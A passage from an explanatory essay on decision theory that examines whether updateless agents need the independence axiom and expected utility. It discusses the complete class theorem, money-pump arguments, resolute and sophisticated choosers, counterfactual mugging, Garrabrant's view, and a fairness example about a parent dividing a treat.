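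In a common objection to independence, a parent has one old car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the car, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. Independence rules this out if the only outcomes are "the older child gets it" and "the younger child gets it". Fallenstein replies that the parent must care about how the decision was made, so "I tossed a coin and the younger child got it" is a separate outcome. If only the 50% chance mattered, the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, as long as both answers were equally likely.

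Fallenstein treats continuity as optional. An agent that violates it might refuse to accept even the tiniest extra chance of endless torture for infinitely many people in order to save a finite number of lives. The agent still has a utility function for its most important concern, the torture, and uses the lives only to break ties. Exact ties should be rare, and an agent with limited computing power can never be sure it has found one, so Fallenstein concludes that it should spend any spare effort improving its estimate of the chance of torture.

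*On The Independence Axiom* accepts this argument within its own setting but rejects the setting, since real agents live through events in order and can't survey every possible history from outside. This objection is fair for an ordinary person who makes one decision after another. It has less force for an agent that follows UDT1.1, because that agent already chooses among tables, as Fallenstein's argument requires.

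But Fallenstein doesn't show that everyone should choose that way. The post ends by describing two ways to apply the theory over time. An agent could choose each action as it comes, taking into account what it will do later, or it could choose a complete plan once and stick to it. Fallenstein leaves readers to consider which is right and whether the difference matters. It matters in counterfactual mugging, because only an agent that sticks to a plan pays.

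### The complete class theorem

Demski prefers to argue from the complete class theorem. In *Complete Class* (2018), he objects to judging an agent's real decisions by how it would do in imaginary games about money, as money-pump and Dutch-book arguments do. The complete class theorem doesn't involve anyone exploiting the agent. It starts from the idea that an agent should never choose a policy if another one dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good in every possible world and better in at least one.

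With two possible worlds, you can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in those worlds. Demski gives an example with three options at (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). None of them dominates another. But if you can randomize, tossing a coin to choose between the last two gives an average of 5.5 in each world, which dominates (2, 2).

Randomizing fills in the gaps between the original points, so the available points form a convex set: the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If a point is undominated, none of the points that would improve on it, which lie above it, to its right, or both, is available. A straight line through the undominated point can therefore separate the available points from the improvements. The direction perpendicular to that line gives each world a weight, and the undominated point has the highest weighted sum of utilities of any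 available point. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one, they look just like a prior. With more than two worlds, the same proof uses a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Demski's set-up assumes that the utility in a world depends only on what the agent does in that world. The geometry doesn't need this assumption, so it also works for counterfactual mugging. With heads first, paying is the point (10,000, −100) and refusing is (0, 0). If h and t are the weights on heads and tails, paying has the higher sum when

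10,000h − 100t > 0

or in other words when t is less than 100 times h. If the weights sum to one, the agent should pay as long as heads has a weight above 1/101, or about 0.0099. A fair coin gives it 0.5.

However, refusing is also undominated, because it does better on tails. It maximizes expected utility under any weighting that gives tails more than 100 times the weight of heads. The theorem even allows heads to have zero weight, as it does for an agent who conditions on tails. Demski first claimed that every undominated policy is optimal for some prior that gives every world a positive probability. The commenter jessicata replied with a counterexample in which a forecaster predicts a coin toss and loses the square of her error. Always forecasting 0% heads is undominated, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails, but it's optimal only for somebody certain of tails.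 Demski corrected the post. He thought the original claim might still hold when there are finitely many actions, but he didn't know how to prove it.

The proof also relies on randomizing, which can be a problem when the agent faces a predictor. Suppose the options are again worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), but a predictor ensures that anyone who randomizes gets nothing. Then no option dominates (2, 2), but no prior makes choosing it maximize expected utility, because under any prior at least one of the other two options has an expected utility of 5.5 or more.

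Demski also sketches a way to derive independence. In the earlier example, both tickets send you to Amsterdam on tails, but on heads the first sends you to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok. If you treat the two results of the toss as separate worlds, and you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, then the first ticket is better in one world and no worse in the other. Anybody who violates independence by taking the second ticket is choosing a dominated option. But this assumes that your preference for Cardiff in the heads world doesn't depend on what you would have got on tails. Someone with Allais's preferences may deny that, and then switching tickets might not be an improvement by her standards.

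### Using the same weights twice

According to jessicata, the main weakness is that the theorem fits weights to a choice after the agent has made it, and the agent may have chosen in some other way. Her example was Nash bargaining, which picks the point where the product of two parties' gains is largest. Here the two parties are the heads world and the tails world. If every mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is available, the product is largest at (5, 5), which fits equal weights. If the first option improves to (20, 0), the product is largest at (10, 5), which requires twice as much weight on tails as on heads. Both choices are undominated, but no single prior explains them. She thought this was an argument against Bayesianism as well. Demski basically agreed and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would result.

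Changing weights can be costly if an agent makes more than one decision. Suppose a bookmaker offers you a bet before Omega's coin toss that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. You think the coin is fair, so you take the bet. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and you refuse. Neither decision is dominated on its own, but together they are one of four possible policies:

| | Heads | Tails |
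|---|---|---|
| Take the bet and pay Omega | +$10,110 | −$200 |
| Decline the bet and pay Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Take the bet and refuse Omega | +$110 | −$100 |
| Decline the bet and refuse Omega | $0 | $0 |

Declining the bet and paying Omega dominates what you did, because it loses the same amount on tails and gains $9,890 more on heads. You took the bet as if tails had less than 1.1 times the weight of heads, but refused Omega as if tails had at least 100 times the weight. Someone who conditions on observations makes both choices, and will reply that the payoffs on heads no longer matter by the time Omega asks.

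The theorem requires the same weights for two decisions only if you treat them as parts of one policy, as UDT1.1 always does. But then the agent makes just one choice, and the theorem guarantees only that some weights fit it. Those weights need not match the odds the agent would quote for the coin, and the agent need not have used the same weights if other policies had been available. To show that the weights stay the same whatever policies are available, you need an argument like Fallenstein's for a single formula that ranks every possible table, and that argument must assume independence.

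Another commenter on *Complete Class*, cousin_it, suggested that an updateless agent could do without probabilities by having a utility function over combined outcomes, each specifying what happens in every possible world, much like Dai's lists of histories. The theorem would then apply to merging two such agents, not to weighting worlds. If their utility functions are U and V, any undominated merger behaves like a single agent that maximizes aU + bV for some a and b, but the theory doesn't determine those numbers.

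### Expectations without a utility function over worlds

Demski later proposed keeping the probabilities and giving up the function that assigns a utility to each complete world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he argues that a rational agent needs expectations but doesn't need such a function. He bases this on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow". If two events can't both happen, the value of "one or the other" must be the average of their values, weighted by probability. An agent can meet this condition without describing a complete world.

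His example is a button that you can press on any day. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. No program can calculate this utility from a record of the whole future, because if the record shows no press so far, the program has to keep looking forever. An agent can still have an expectation. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pressing the button, a 1/4 chance of pressing it on the first day, a 1/8 chance of pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. (In practice, as Demski notes, such an agent would press the button at once.)

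This agent conditions on each day that passes, so giving up a utility function over worlds doesn't make an agent updateless. But an updateless agent could also do without such a function. It could assign a value to the event that it follows a certain policy, and compare policies by those values, without first conditioning on what it has seen.

Demski would go further and let the agent revise its expectations in any way that isn't too easy to exploit with bets. He takes this standard from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, so his proposal is relevant to the gap Dai left in 2009, though it doesn't clearly fill that gap. Demski admits that where delay brings some real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually do so. A reviewer in the comments agreed that defining utility over a physical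 world the agent doesn't fully understand is a real problem. But the reviewer doubted that anyone needs utility functions that can't be computed, and wanted Demski to specify what language the events are stated in and how their values should change with observation.

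## The money-pump argument for independence and the step an updateless agent rejects

Demski distrusts arguments about imaginary games with money, but they are still the popular case for independence. Yudkowsky gives a well-known one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay on why expected utility matters. In his example, someone who violates independence pays to flip a switch and then pays again to flip it back.

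### Two pennies

Yudkowsky adapts Allais's problem, and asks you to choose between 1A and 1B, and then between 2A and 2B:

| Gamble | Prize |
|---|---|
| 1A | $1,000,000 for certain |
| 1B | 90% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most prefer 2B to 2A. No utility function allows both preferences. Give the outcome of winning nothing a utility of 0. Preferring 1A then means that

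u($1,000,000) > 0.9 × u($5,000,000)

and preferring 2B means that

0.45 × u($5,000,000) > 0.5 × u($1,000,000)

If you double both sides of the second line, it contradicts the first. Yudkowsky advises asking whether the extra $4,000,000 would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first $1,000,000 would. If so, you should choose 1B and 2B, and if not, 1A and 2A.

The money pump works because the second pair of gambles is a 50% chance of playing the first pair. Yudkowsky shows you a switch with two settings, A and B, which starts at A. In a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now you are choosing between 1A and 1B, so you pay another penny to move the switch back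 to A.

You are two cents poorer than if you had never touched the switch. If the coin had landed heads, you would have been one cent poorer. Leaving the switch alone therefore dominates your strategy.

The argument depends on how you update between the two payments. "Having observed the coin and updated on its state," Yudkowsky writes, you now think you have a 90% chance of $5,000,000, and by hypothesis you would rather have $1,000,000 for certain. But that hypothesis was about someone who chose between 1A and 1B without any coin toss beforehand. Yudkowsky applies that person's preference to someone who has just seen tails, as if heads had never been possible.

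An updateless agent also believes that the coin landed tails and that setting B now has a 90% chance of paying out. That doesn't mean she must value the two settings as she would have if there had never been a coin. If she decided before the toss that the best plan was to move the switch to B and leave it there, she can keep her second penny, having spent one cent on a gamble she preferred to the one she had.

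In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he believes the real argument is the complete class theorem. He also considers someone who says she values the feeling of certainty for its own sake. He allows that people can value such feelings, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance at another $4,000,000.

### Hammond's result

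The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988, which *On The Independence Axiom* treats as the best case for independence. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy the axiom if it has two properties. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that after an observation, the agent carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. The second is separability, which means that the agent's choice at any point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Hammond called separability "consequentialism", but it is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name.

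A small tree is enough to prove the result. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B. Otherwise it receives a fixed prize C and has nothing to choose. It can make two plans:

| | Probability p | Probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to take A | A | C |
| Plan to take B | B | C |

Suppose the agent prefers A to B when nothing else is involved. If it reaches the choice between A and B, C is no longer possible, so separability requires it to choose as it would if C had never been possible, and it takes A. By dynamic consistency, it does what it planned, so it must have planned to take A. So at the start it preferred a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C.

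The proof also works in reverse. If the agent prefers the mixture containing A, it plans to take A, and by dynamic consistency it does so when the time comes. By separability, it would also have taken A if C had never been possible, so it prefers A to B. Since p and C could be anything, this is the independence axiom. (The proof ignores ties, and assumes that the agent ranks plans by how probable they make each outcome.)

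In Yudkowsky's example, A is the certain $1,000,000, B is the 90% chance of $5,000,000, C is nothing and p is 0.5. Someone with the popular preferences plans to take B. If she is separable but not dynamically consistent, she takes A after seeing tails. If she is dynamically consistent but not separable, she takes B, even though she would have taken A if there had been no coin. She violates independence either way, so neither premise establishes the axiom by itself.

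*On The Independence Axiom* argues that dynamic consistency is what protects people from money pumps. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent pays the second penny because she changes her mind, so an agent who sticks to her plan never pays it. But agents can avoid making plans they will later abandon in more than one way, and not all of these ways protect them from money pumps.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

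Suppose three people all have the popular preferences. The first is a naive chooser, who selects whichever plan looks best now without asking whether she will follow it. She moves the switch to B, intending to leave it there. After seeing tails, she makes a new plan and pays to move it back, so she loses both pennies. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes her from a myopic chooser, who treats every choice as the only one she will make. The myopic chooser also loses both pennies.

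A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She uses backward induction, starting with the last choice and working backwards. She can tell that after tails she would pay to move the switch back to A, so she doesn't pay to move it to B in the first place, and she loses nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that she is immune to money pumps, though it grants that another plan may dominate hers.

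Gustafsson describes a pump that does work on her, and traces it to Hammond. Suppose the switch starts at B, the setting she prefers before the toss. If the coin lands tails, an exploiter will offer to move it to A for free. Before the toss, he offers to go away and leave it at B if she gives him a penny. She knows that she would accept the free move after tails, so refusing to pay now amounts to choosing 2A. She prefers 2B less a penny to 2A, so she pays. But if she had turned down both offers, she would have had 2B without paying, and would have been a penny better off however the coin and the gamble turned out.

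Edward McClennen described the resolute chooser in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. She evaluates the whole decision tree before any uncertainty is resolved, adopts the plan she likes best and carries it out without reconsidering. If the switch starts at A, she pays one penny to move it to B and refuses to pay another. If it starts at B, she refuses both of the exploiter's offers.

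| | Switch starts at A | Switch starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays to move it to B, then pays to move it back | Pays nothing, but moves it to A after tails |
| Sophisticated | Leaves it at A and pays nothing | Pays a penny to keep it at B |
| Resolute | Pays to move it to B and leaves it there | Leaves it at B and pays nothing |

Only the resolute chooser avoids both pumps. Gustafsson agrees that sticking to a plan would prevent the loss, but argues that it is irrational to stick to one you would now rather abandon.

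The people in Allais's original problem never choose between A and B alone, so Gustafsson uses a different pump against them. Many people prefer $1,000,000 for certain (L1) to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5,000,000, an 89% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (L2). They also prefer a 10% chance of $5,000,000 (L4) to an 11% chance of $1,000,000 (L3).

Suppose that a fair coin will give such a person L2 on heads and L3 on tails. After the toss, she can pay $2 to exchange L2 for L1, or L3 for L4, and she would pay in either case. But viewed from before the toss, the exchanges don't change her overall odds. With or without them, she has a 5% chance of $5,000,000, a 50% chance of $1,000,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will pay $2 for no improvement, so she will pay $1 before the toss to stop the exploiter from making his offers. A resolute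 chooser would instead plan to refuse them.

McClennen's resolute chooser resembles an updateless agent, but she needs an earlier plan to follow. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you have no such plan. A UDT agent pays anyway, because it does what it would have planned to do.

### How much depends on separability

Gustafsson states separability as an explicit premise. In his version, whether it is rational to choose an option doesn't depend on any part of the decision tree that you can't reach from where you are. He uses this premise to predict that the sophisticated chooser will let the exploiter move the switch to A after tails. He also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. He considers preferences irrational if they would force you to do this in even one possible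 situation, however unlikely.

The pump that starts with the switch at B works on anyone who prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A, though not on someone who is indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson explains in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of independence need different assumptions. To handle indifference, he makes A slightly worse, but not so much that the person stops preferring it to B. She should then prefer the mixture containing B to the one containing the worsened A, so the original pump works again. This step relies on completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson also defends those axioms with money pumps, and separability is a premise in each of those pumps.

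Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and that you prefer less sugar when you can't taste a difference. You can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three. You then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which violates transitivity.

You have a cup with one lump, and an exploiter will make you up to three offers. He first offers to leave you alone with your cup if you pay him a penny. If you refuse, he will offer to swap your cup for one with two lumps, and if you refuse that, for one with three. You would accept the three-lump cup, because you prefer it to yours. When he offers two lumps, you are therefore choosing between two and three, and you would accept because you prefer two. When he asks for a penny, you are choosing between two lumps and your present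 cup less a penny, so you pay as long as you prefer one lump to two by more than a penny. If you had refused all three offers, you would have kept your cup for free.

This pump comes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Earlier pumps for people with foresight relied on the assumption that you would keep trusting your own rationality even after acting irrationally. Here the exploiter collects his money at the first step, so the argument doesn't need that assumption. The argument still needs separability, because it requires that you would accept the three-lump cup without caring that you had already turned down two lumps. A resolute chooser could plan to keep her original cup and stick to that plan.

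The argument for completeness uses separability in an odder way. Suppose you have an apple and can't say whether you would rather have an orange, and that a few pennies wouldn't settle it. An exploiter makes these offers in order, stopping as soon as you accept one:

| Offer | What you get if you accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | Your apple, less one penny |
| 2 | Your apple, less two pennies |
| 3 | An orange |
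| 4 | An orange, less one penny |

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the apple for free. At the fourth offer, you might accept or refuse, because you can't rank an apple against an orange that costs a penny. Accepting the free orange at the third offer would therefore be safer, since refusing it could lead you to pay for the same orange and couldn't get you anything you prefer. At the second offer, you might choose either an apple that costs two pennies or a free orange. So you pay one penny at the start to avoid the risk of paying two.

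An agent that remembers turning down a free orange could easily refuse to pay for one a moment later. Gustafsson's premise makes that memory irrelevant, because the free orange is no longer available. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong question, objects that every kind of agent he uses, including the sophisticated ones, depends on this premise.

His argument for continuity doesn't assume separability, but it does assume the other three axioms. So if you reject separability, his book gives you no reason to accept any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. You may have other reasons to accept some of them. For example, an agent whose preferences among policies run in a circle may have no best policy, which is a problem even if it chooses only once. Violating independence doesn't cause this problem, since an agent can rank every lottery from best to worst without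 satisfying that axiom. Garrabrant concludes that an updateless agent doesn't need a utility function.

### Why UDT and FDT must reject it

Separability rules out paying in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, you can lose $100 or keep it. You would face the same two outcomes if a stranger asked you for $100 and offered nothing in return, and you would refuse. Under separability, only what can still happen matters, so you must refuse Omega too. A UDT agent violates separability because it refuses the stranger but pays Omega.

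An FDT agent must reject separability for the same reason. In the transparent Newcomb problem, separability requires her to take both boxes once she sees that the second is full, but she takes only one.

Gustafsson defends separability by arguing that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. If you could have kept your apple but gave it up, that shouldn't affect what you choose now. This reasoning is sensible for the apple but doesn't fit Omega's prize very well, because how much Omega would have given you on heads depends on what you do on tails. An updateless agent therefore doesn't regard the prize as settled before she decides.

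That reply doesn't help the person at Yudkowsky's switch, however, because she gets nothing on heads regardless of what she would do on tails. You can accept a narrower form of separability, under which you ignore a branch you can no longer reach unless what happens there depends on what you do here. You could then pay Omega, but you would still have to satisfy independence, because the prize C in Hammond's proof is fixed and the proof needs only the narrower principle.

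An agent that maximizes expected utility over policies already follows this narrower principle, since a fixed prize adds the same amount to every policy's value. But that can't be her reason for maximizing expected utility. She also can't say that a branch stops mattering once she knows it didn't happen, because she rejected that idea when she paid Omega. If she cares about both branches, she might also care about how their outcomes combine. For instance, she might want to be sure of doing well in at least one branch, and then the size of C could affect her choice between A and B.

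Gustafsson also answers an objection from Thoma, who argued in 2020 that money-pump arguments combine two standards of rationality. One is that you should do as well as you can by the prospects open to you now, and the other is that you should do so by the prospects that were open to you at the start. The sophisticated chooser can't meet both, because after tails she prefers A, while at the start she preferred the plan to keep B. Gustafsson replies that her preferences are irrational because they keep her from meeting both. He sees no problem with using both standards, since they never conflict for someone who maximizes expected utility.

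They conflict in counterfactual mugging, though not in his decision trees, which contain no predictors. Suppose somebody who conditions first and then maximizes expected utility learns tonight that Omega will toss its coin tomorrow. She knows that she would refuse to pay after tails, so the game is worth nothing to her. A lawyer then offers, for a $1 fee, to draw up a contract that binds her to pay Omega. With the contract, the game is worth $4,949 to her after the fee, so she signs. She now gets $9,999 on heads and loses $101 on tails. If she were willing to pay Omega without a contract, she would get $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails. She satisfies all four axioms, yet she pays a dollar for the same reason that the sophisticated chooser pays a penny to keep the switch at B.

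## The view that updateless agents need no utility function

An agent who rejects separability might keep expected utility for some other reason, but Garrabrant thinks nothing obliges her to. Such doubts predate UDT. Two months before he posted his algorithm, Dai wrote a short LessWrong post about cases where the independence axiom seems to fail. He recalled in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that UDT came partly out of the discussion that followed.

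### Not knowing where you are

Dai suggested that the independence axiom is attractive because only one possible world is actual, so your preference between A and B in one world shouldn't depend on what happens in another. But you can also be unsure where you are within a world, or what time it is, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. Several places in one world can all be actual, and what happens in one can affect what you want in another.

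His example is a game with vaccines. Somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to be immune. Exactly one of the vaccines works, but you have no idea which. You and your copy think alike, so you will both press the same button.

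| Button | Chance that you are immune | Chance that at least one of you is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 100% |

Pressing C is obviously the best choice, but you can't work this out by valuing what happens in each room separately. You want whichever vaccine your copy isn't getting, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility by itself. You could instead assign utilities to what happens to both of you, such as "we both get vaccine A". Button C then has the highest expected utility, but your probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

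The game therefore doesn't undermine expected utility for uncertainty about which world is actual. Nesov replied that the trouble extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other, as in counterfactual mugging. He considered independence a good enough approximation for now, but expected it to fail as agents get better at working out what would happen in other possible worlds. Dai wondered whether agents in every possible world, if they can all bargain with each other, might adopt one set of preferences as a compromise. Those preferences wouldn't necessarily maximize expected utility.

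### Garrabrant's argument

Garrabrant went further in December 2022, when he called expected utility maximization a mistake. He meant a mistake in the theory of rational choice, which is a much stronger claim than saying that people don't have utility functions.

He thinks reflective stability requires an agent to be updateless. But every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about worlds its observations rule out. Anyone who accepts updatelessness has therefore lost her reason to maximize expected utility. His example was Yudkowsky's switch.

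*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) makes the assumption even though it starts from a problem close to Dai's and offers a way for agents to choose without assigning probabilities to where they are. It explains the value of independence in the usual way, by arguing that an agent who violates the axiom will change her preferences once a lottery is partly resolved, and that other people can exploit the change. But an updateless agent's preferences needn't change at that point.

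One commenter objected that the switch has little to do with counterfactual mugging, since no predictor is involved. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant to apply Omega's case directly to the switch. He meant that the argument about the switch relies on a step that updateless theorists reject elsewhere, so they should be open to agents who reject it here too. This removes a reason for accepting the independence axiom without giving a reason to violate it. A person could still ignore ruled-out branches whenever nothing in them depends on her choice.

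Garrabrant said that rational agents can have a utility function but don't have to. He also distinguished updatelessness, which for him means only that an agent doesn't discard worlds, from UDT, which is a specific proposal. Instead of a utility function, UDT could take a complete ordering of lotteries, which ranks any two of them and may include ties. The ordering wouldn't have to satisfy independence. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent would follow whichever policy led to the lottery it ranked highest.

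He didn't think anybody had a coherent decision theory yet. He was confident only that anyone convinced by the usual style of argument for independence should probably also be convinced by arguments for updating, which would make them reflectively unstable. In another discussion he admitted that giving up updating makes everything messy and confusing, especially when the uncertainty is about logic, but said reflective stability matters enough to him to accept this.

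One worry is that this position undermines the case for paying Omega, which rested on an expected gain of $4,950. An agent who doesn't have to maximize expected utility need not find that gain persuasive. If she ranks policies by their worst result, she is updateless in Garrabrant's sense and still refuses to pay.

However, a case described by a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* gives her a reason to be updateless that doesn't involve averages. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $1 however it lands. Omega has also predicted what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and it penalizes you if you would have refused. If the penalty is $1,000, these are the results:

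| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$1 | −$1 |
| Always refuse | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Pay only on heads | −$1,001 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$1,001 |

A causal decision theorist who has seen the coin refuses to pay, since paying now won't cancel a penalty that depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She refuses on both heads and tails, so she loses $1,000 in both worlds. Someone who always pays does better in both. You can see this without knowing the probability of heads or deciding how to weigh the two worlds.

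### Arguments that mention no observation

Garrabrant's claim covers every argument for utility that he knew of, but several well-known arguments don't have anyone observing anything.

Some of these are not about utility. *There Are No Coherence Theorems* points out that Dutch books constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, and so does Cox's theorem, which shows that beliefs satisfying certain axioms behave like probabilities. An agent could have coherent probabilities and still rank lotteries by their worst prize.

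Another argument confuses independence with the reduction of compound lotteries, the rule that you multiply out the probabilities and look only at the final odds. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* defended independence by saying that a 50% chance of a lottery between an apple and a banana, with equal odds, is just a 25% chance of each, and that anyone who disagrees seems to care about the gambling itself. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) separates the reduction rule from compound independence, under which replacing one lottery inside a larger one with a lottery you prefer improves the larger one. You need both to get expected utility. The agent who ranks lotteries by their worst prize follows the reduction rule but violates independence. She prefers $2 to $1, yet is indifferent between a 50%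 chance of $2 and a 50% chance of $1 if she otherwise gets nothing.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave a better argument. Your preference between red and white wine may depend on whether you are having fish, because you will have the wine and the fish together. But a coin can't land both heads and tails, so the prize on tails can't spoil or improve the prize on heads. This argument doesn't involve observation or the passage of time, but it relies on the idea that the tails prize isn't real if the coin lands heads. An updateless agent thinks an unreal branch can matter even after she has seen the coin, so she can hardly say that its unreality makes it irrelevant beforehand.

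Fallenstein's argument about lookup tables is the hardest for Garrabrant to answer, because the agent chooses once among complete plans. But in the example of Omega's letter, Fallenstein values the bet separately for the case where Omega is still around and the case where it has left. This assumes that each case has a value of its own, and you can object to that if you care about how the results in the two cases fit together. It is a different assumption from the one that you stop caring about a case once you have ruled it out, and an updateless agent could accept one and reject the other.

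The complete class theorem also does not require observations, but it only fits weights to a policy the agent has already chosen. So Garrabrant's claim holds for money pumps but not for the static arguments, which instead rely on judging each branch separately.

### One decision and nothing to compare it with

Nesov had a different reason for doubting that updateless agents need expected utility. An agent's decisions can be coherent with each other only if it makes more than one, and an agent that picks a whole policy makes a single decision in a single situation. Asking what it would have picked from a different set of policies means imagining that somebody forbids most of its policies after it has settled its preferences and before it chooses, and that it updates on the news. This doesn't happen to an agent that chooses only once.

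Another participant applied this to lotteries. The agent's prior permanently fixes the probabilities, and a policy determines only which outcomes go with them. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent never has to decide what it would do if the coin had a 1% chance of landing heads. One agent may prefer the results of paying and another the results of refusing, and neither needs utilities to multiply by the probabilities.

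This view is more radical than Garrabrant's proposal, which still has the agent rank every possible lottery, including those it will never be offered. Fallenstein wanted such a ranking because whoever writes an agent's formula can't foresee which policies the agent will find. A designer might accept that reason and still want a ranking that violates independence.

Nesov thought that some kind of coherence, though it is unclear which, belongs in any decision theory, and he didn't conclude that expected utility is a mistake. An updateless agent's actions can look incoherent when examined one at a time, as when it pays Omega but refuses a stranger. Only the decision that produced both actions connects them. An updateful agent's actions fit together differently. No single decision covers them all, but Nesov suggested that they too may belong to a single entity with consistent preferences. In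 his view, expected utility has agents update when they shouldn't, and updatelessness has no concept of coherence, so neither in its present form can be used to refute the other. Garrabrant agreed that UDT gives us no reason to talk about coherence, but he still saw no reason to think that rational agents would end up with utility functions.

### The parent with one treat

Mark Machina's example of a parent shows how preferences that violate independence can stay consistent when an agent acts on them. Without that consistency, they would be little use to an updateless agent. The example comes from a debate among economists that Machina reviewed at length in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989).

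The parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. Like the parent with the old car, she doesn't mind which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin. Suppose she scores each policy by

V = √(P(Ann gets it) × P(Ben gets it))

A fair coin scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Giving the treat to either child for certain scores √(1 × 0) = 0. This violates independence, which requires any mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either.

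The parent tosses the coin and Ann wins. If the parent conditions on this result and then applies her formula, giving Ann the treat scores 0, while a new toss scores 0.5. If a toss costs a penny, and a penny is worth less to her than half a point, she pays for another one. The same is true after every toss, so she keeps paying and neither child ever gets the treat. Dekel and colleagues add that the dilemma looks even worse if the parent slightly prefers one child, because after the toss she would never choose to give the treat to the other.

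A parent who keeps to her policy does the calculation from before the toss. Suppose that when Ann wins, the parent gives her the treat with probability q and otherwise gives it to Ben, and that Ben always gets it when he wins. Ann's overall chance is q/2 and Ben's is 1 − q/2, so

V = √(q/2 × (1 − q/2))

| After Ann wins | q | Ann's overall chance | Ben's overall chance | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
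| Give it to Ann | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Toss again | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

She gives Ann the treat and pays nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson solve the puzzle the same way in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They point out that another toss would leave one child with an overall chance of three quarters and the other with one quarter. The parent could restore equal chances by planning to toss again whoever wins, but that would cost her a penny without improving her score.

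This parent knows that Ann won but still counts the branch in which Ben would have won, because his chance of winning makes it fair to give Ann the treat now. According to Dekel and colleagues, Machina answers that an agent should derive her later preferences from her earlier ones, taking into account the risks she has already borne, so that her choices before and after the toss always agree. *Who Are I* (2021) reports that Machina called people like this γ-people. It also notes that few studies have examined how real people update their preferences as uncertainty resolves, so there is little evidence for the common assumption that they apply the same formula at every stage.

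The argument that UDT1.1 is reflectively stable doesn't require independence, so it also applies to the parent. It requires only that some policy ranks highest and that others respond to her policy rather than her formula.

She must, however, choose her responses to heads and tails together. Suppose she thinks of using a coin only after seeing that it landed heads. "Ann on heads, Ben on tails" and "Ben on heads, Ann on tails" both score 0.5. But if she breaks the tie in Ann's favor after looking, she would have done the same after seeing tails. Her real policy is then to give Ann the treat every time, which scores 0. Bradley and Stefánsson recommend that a fair decision maker avoid finding out how the coin landed until she has decided who gets what on each outcome. An agent that follows UDT1.1 could look first, as long as its rule for choosing between tied policies didn't depend on what it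 saw.

Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a harder case, which in terms of the treat adds a third child, Cal. The parent can give Cal the whole treat or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, in which case the winner gets slightly less than a whole treat. She tosses the coin to spread the chances, but once it has landed, she could avoid the waste by giving Cal the whole treat. A naive parent does so, while a sophisticated parent foresees this and gives it to Cal at the start. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the parent needn't do either. Having a chance was good for both Ann and Ben, and she would destroy that benefit if she ignored the result, so she has a reason to follow the coin even after it lands. Gustafsson considers it irrational to stick to a plan you would now rather abandon. Their argument partly answers that objection, because this parent doesn't want to abandon her plan.

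### Geometric rationality

The parent's score is a geometric average, which raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

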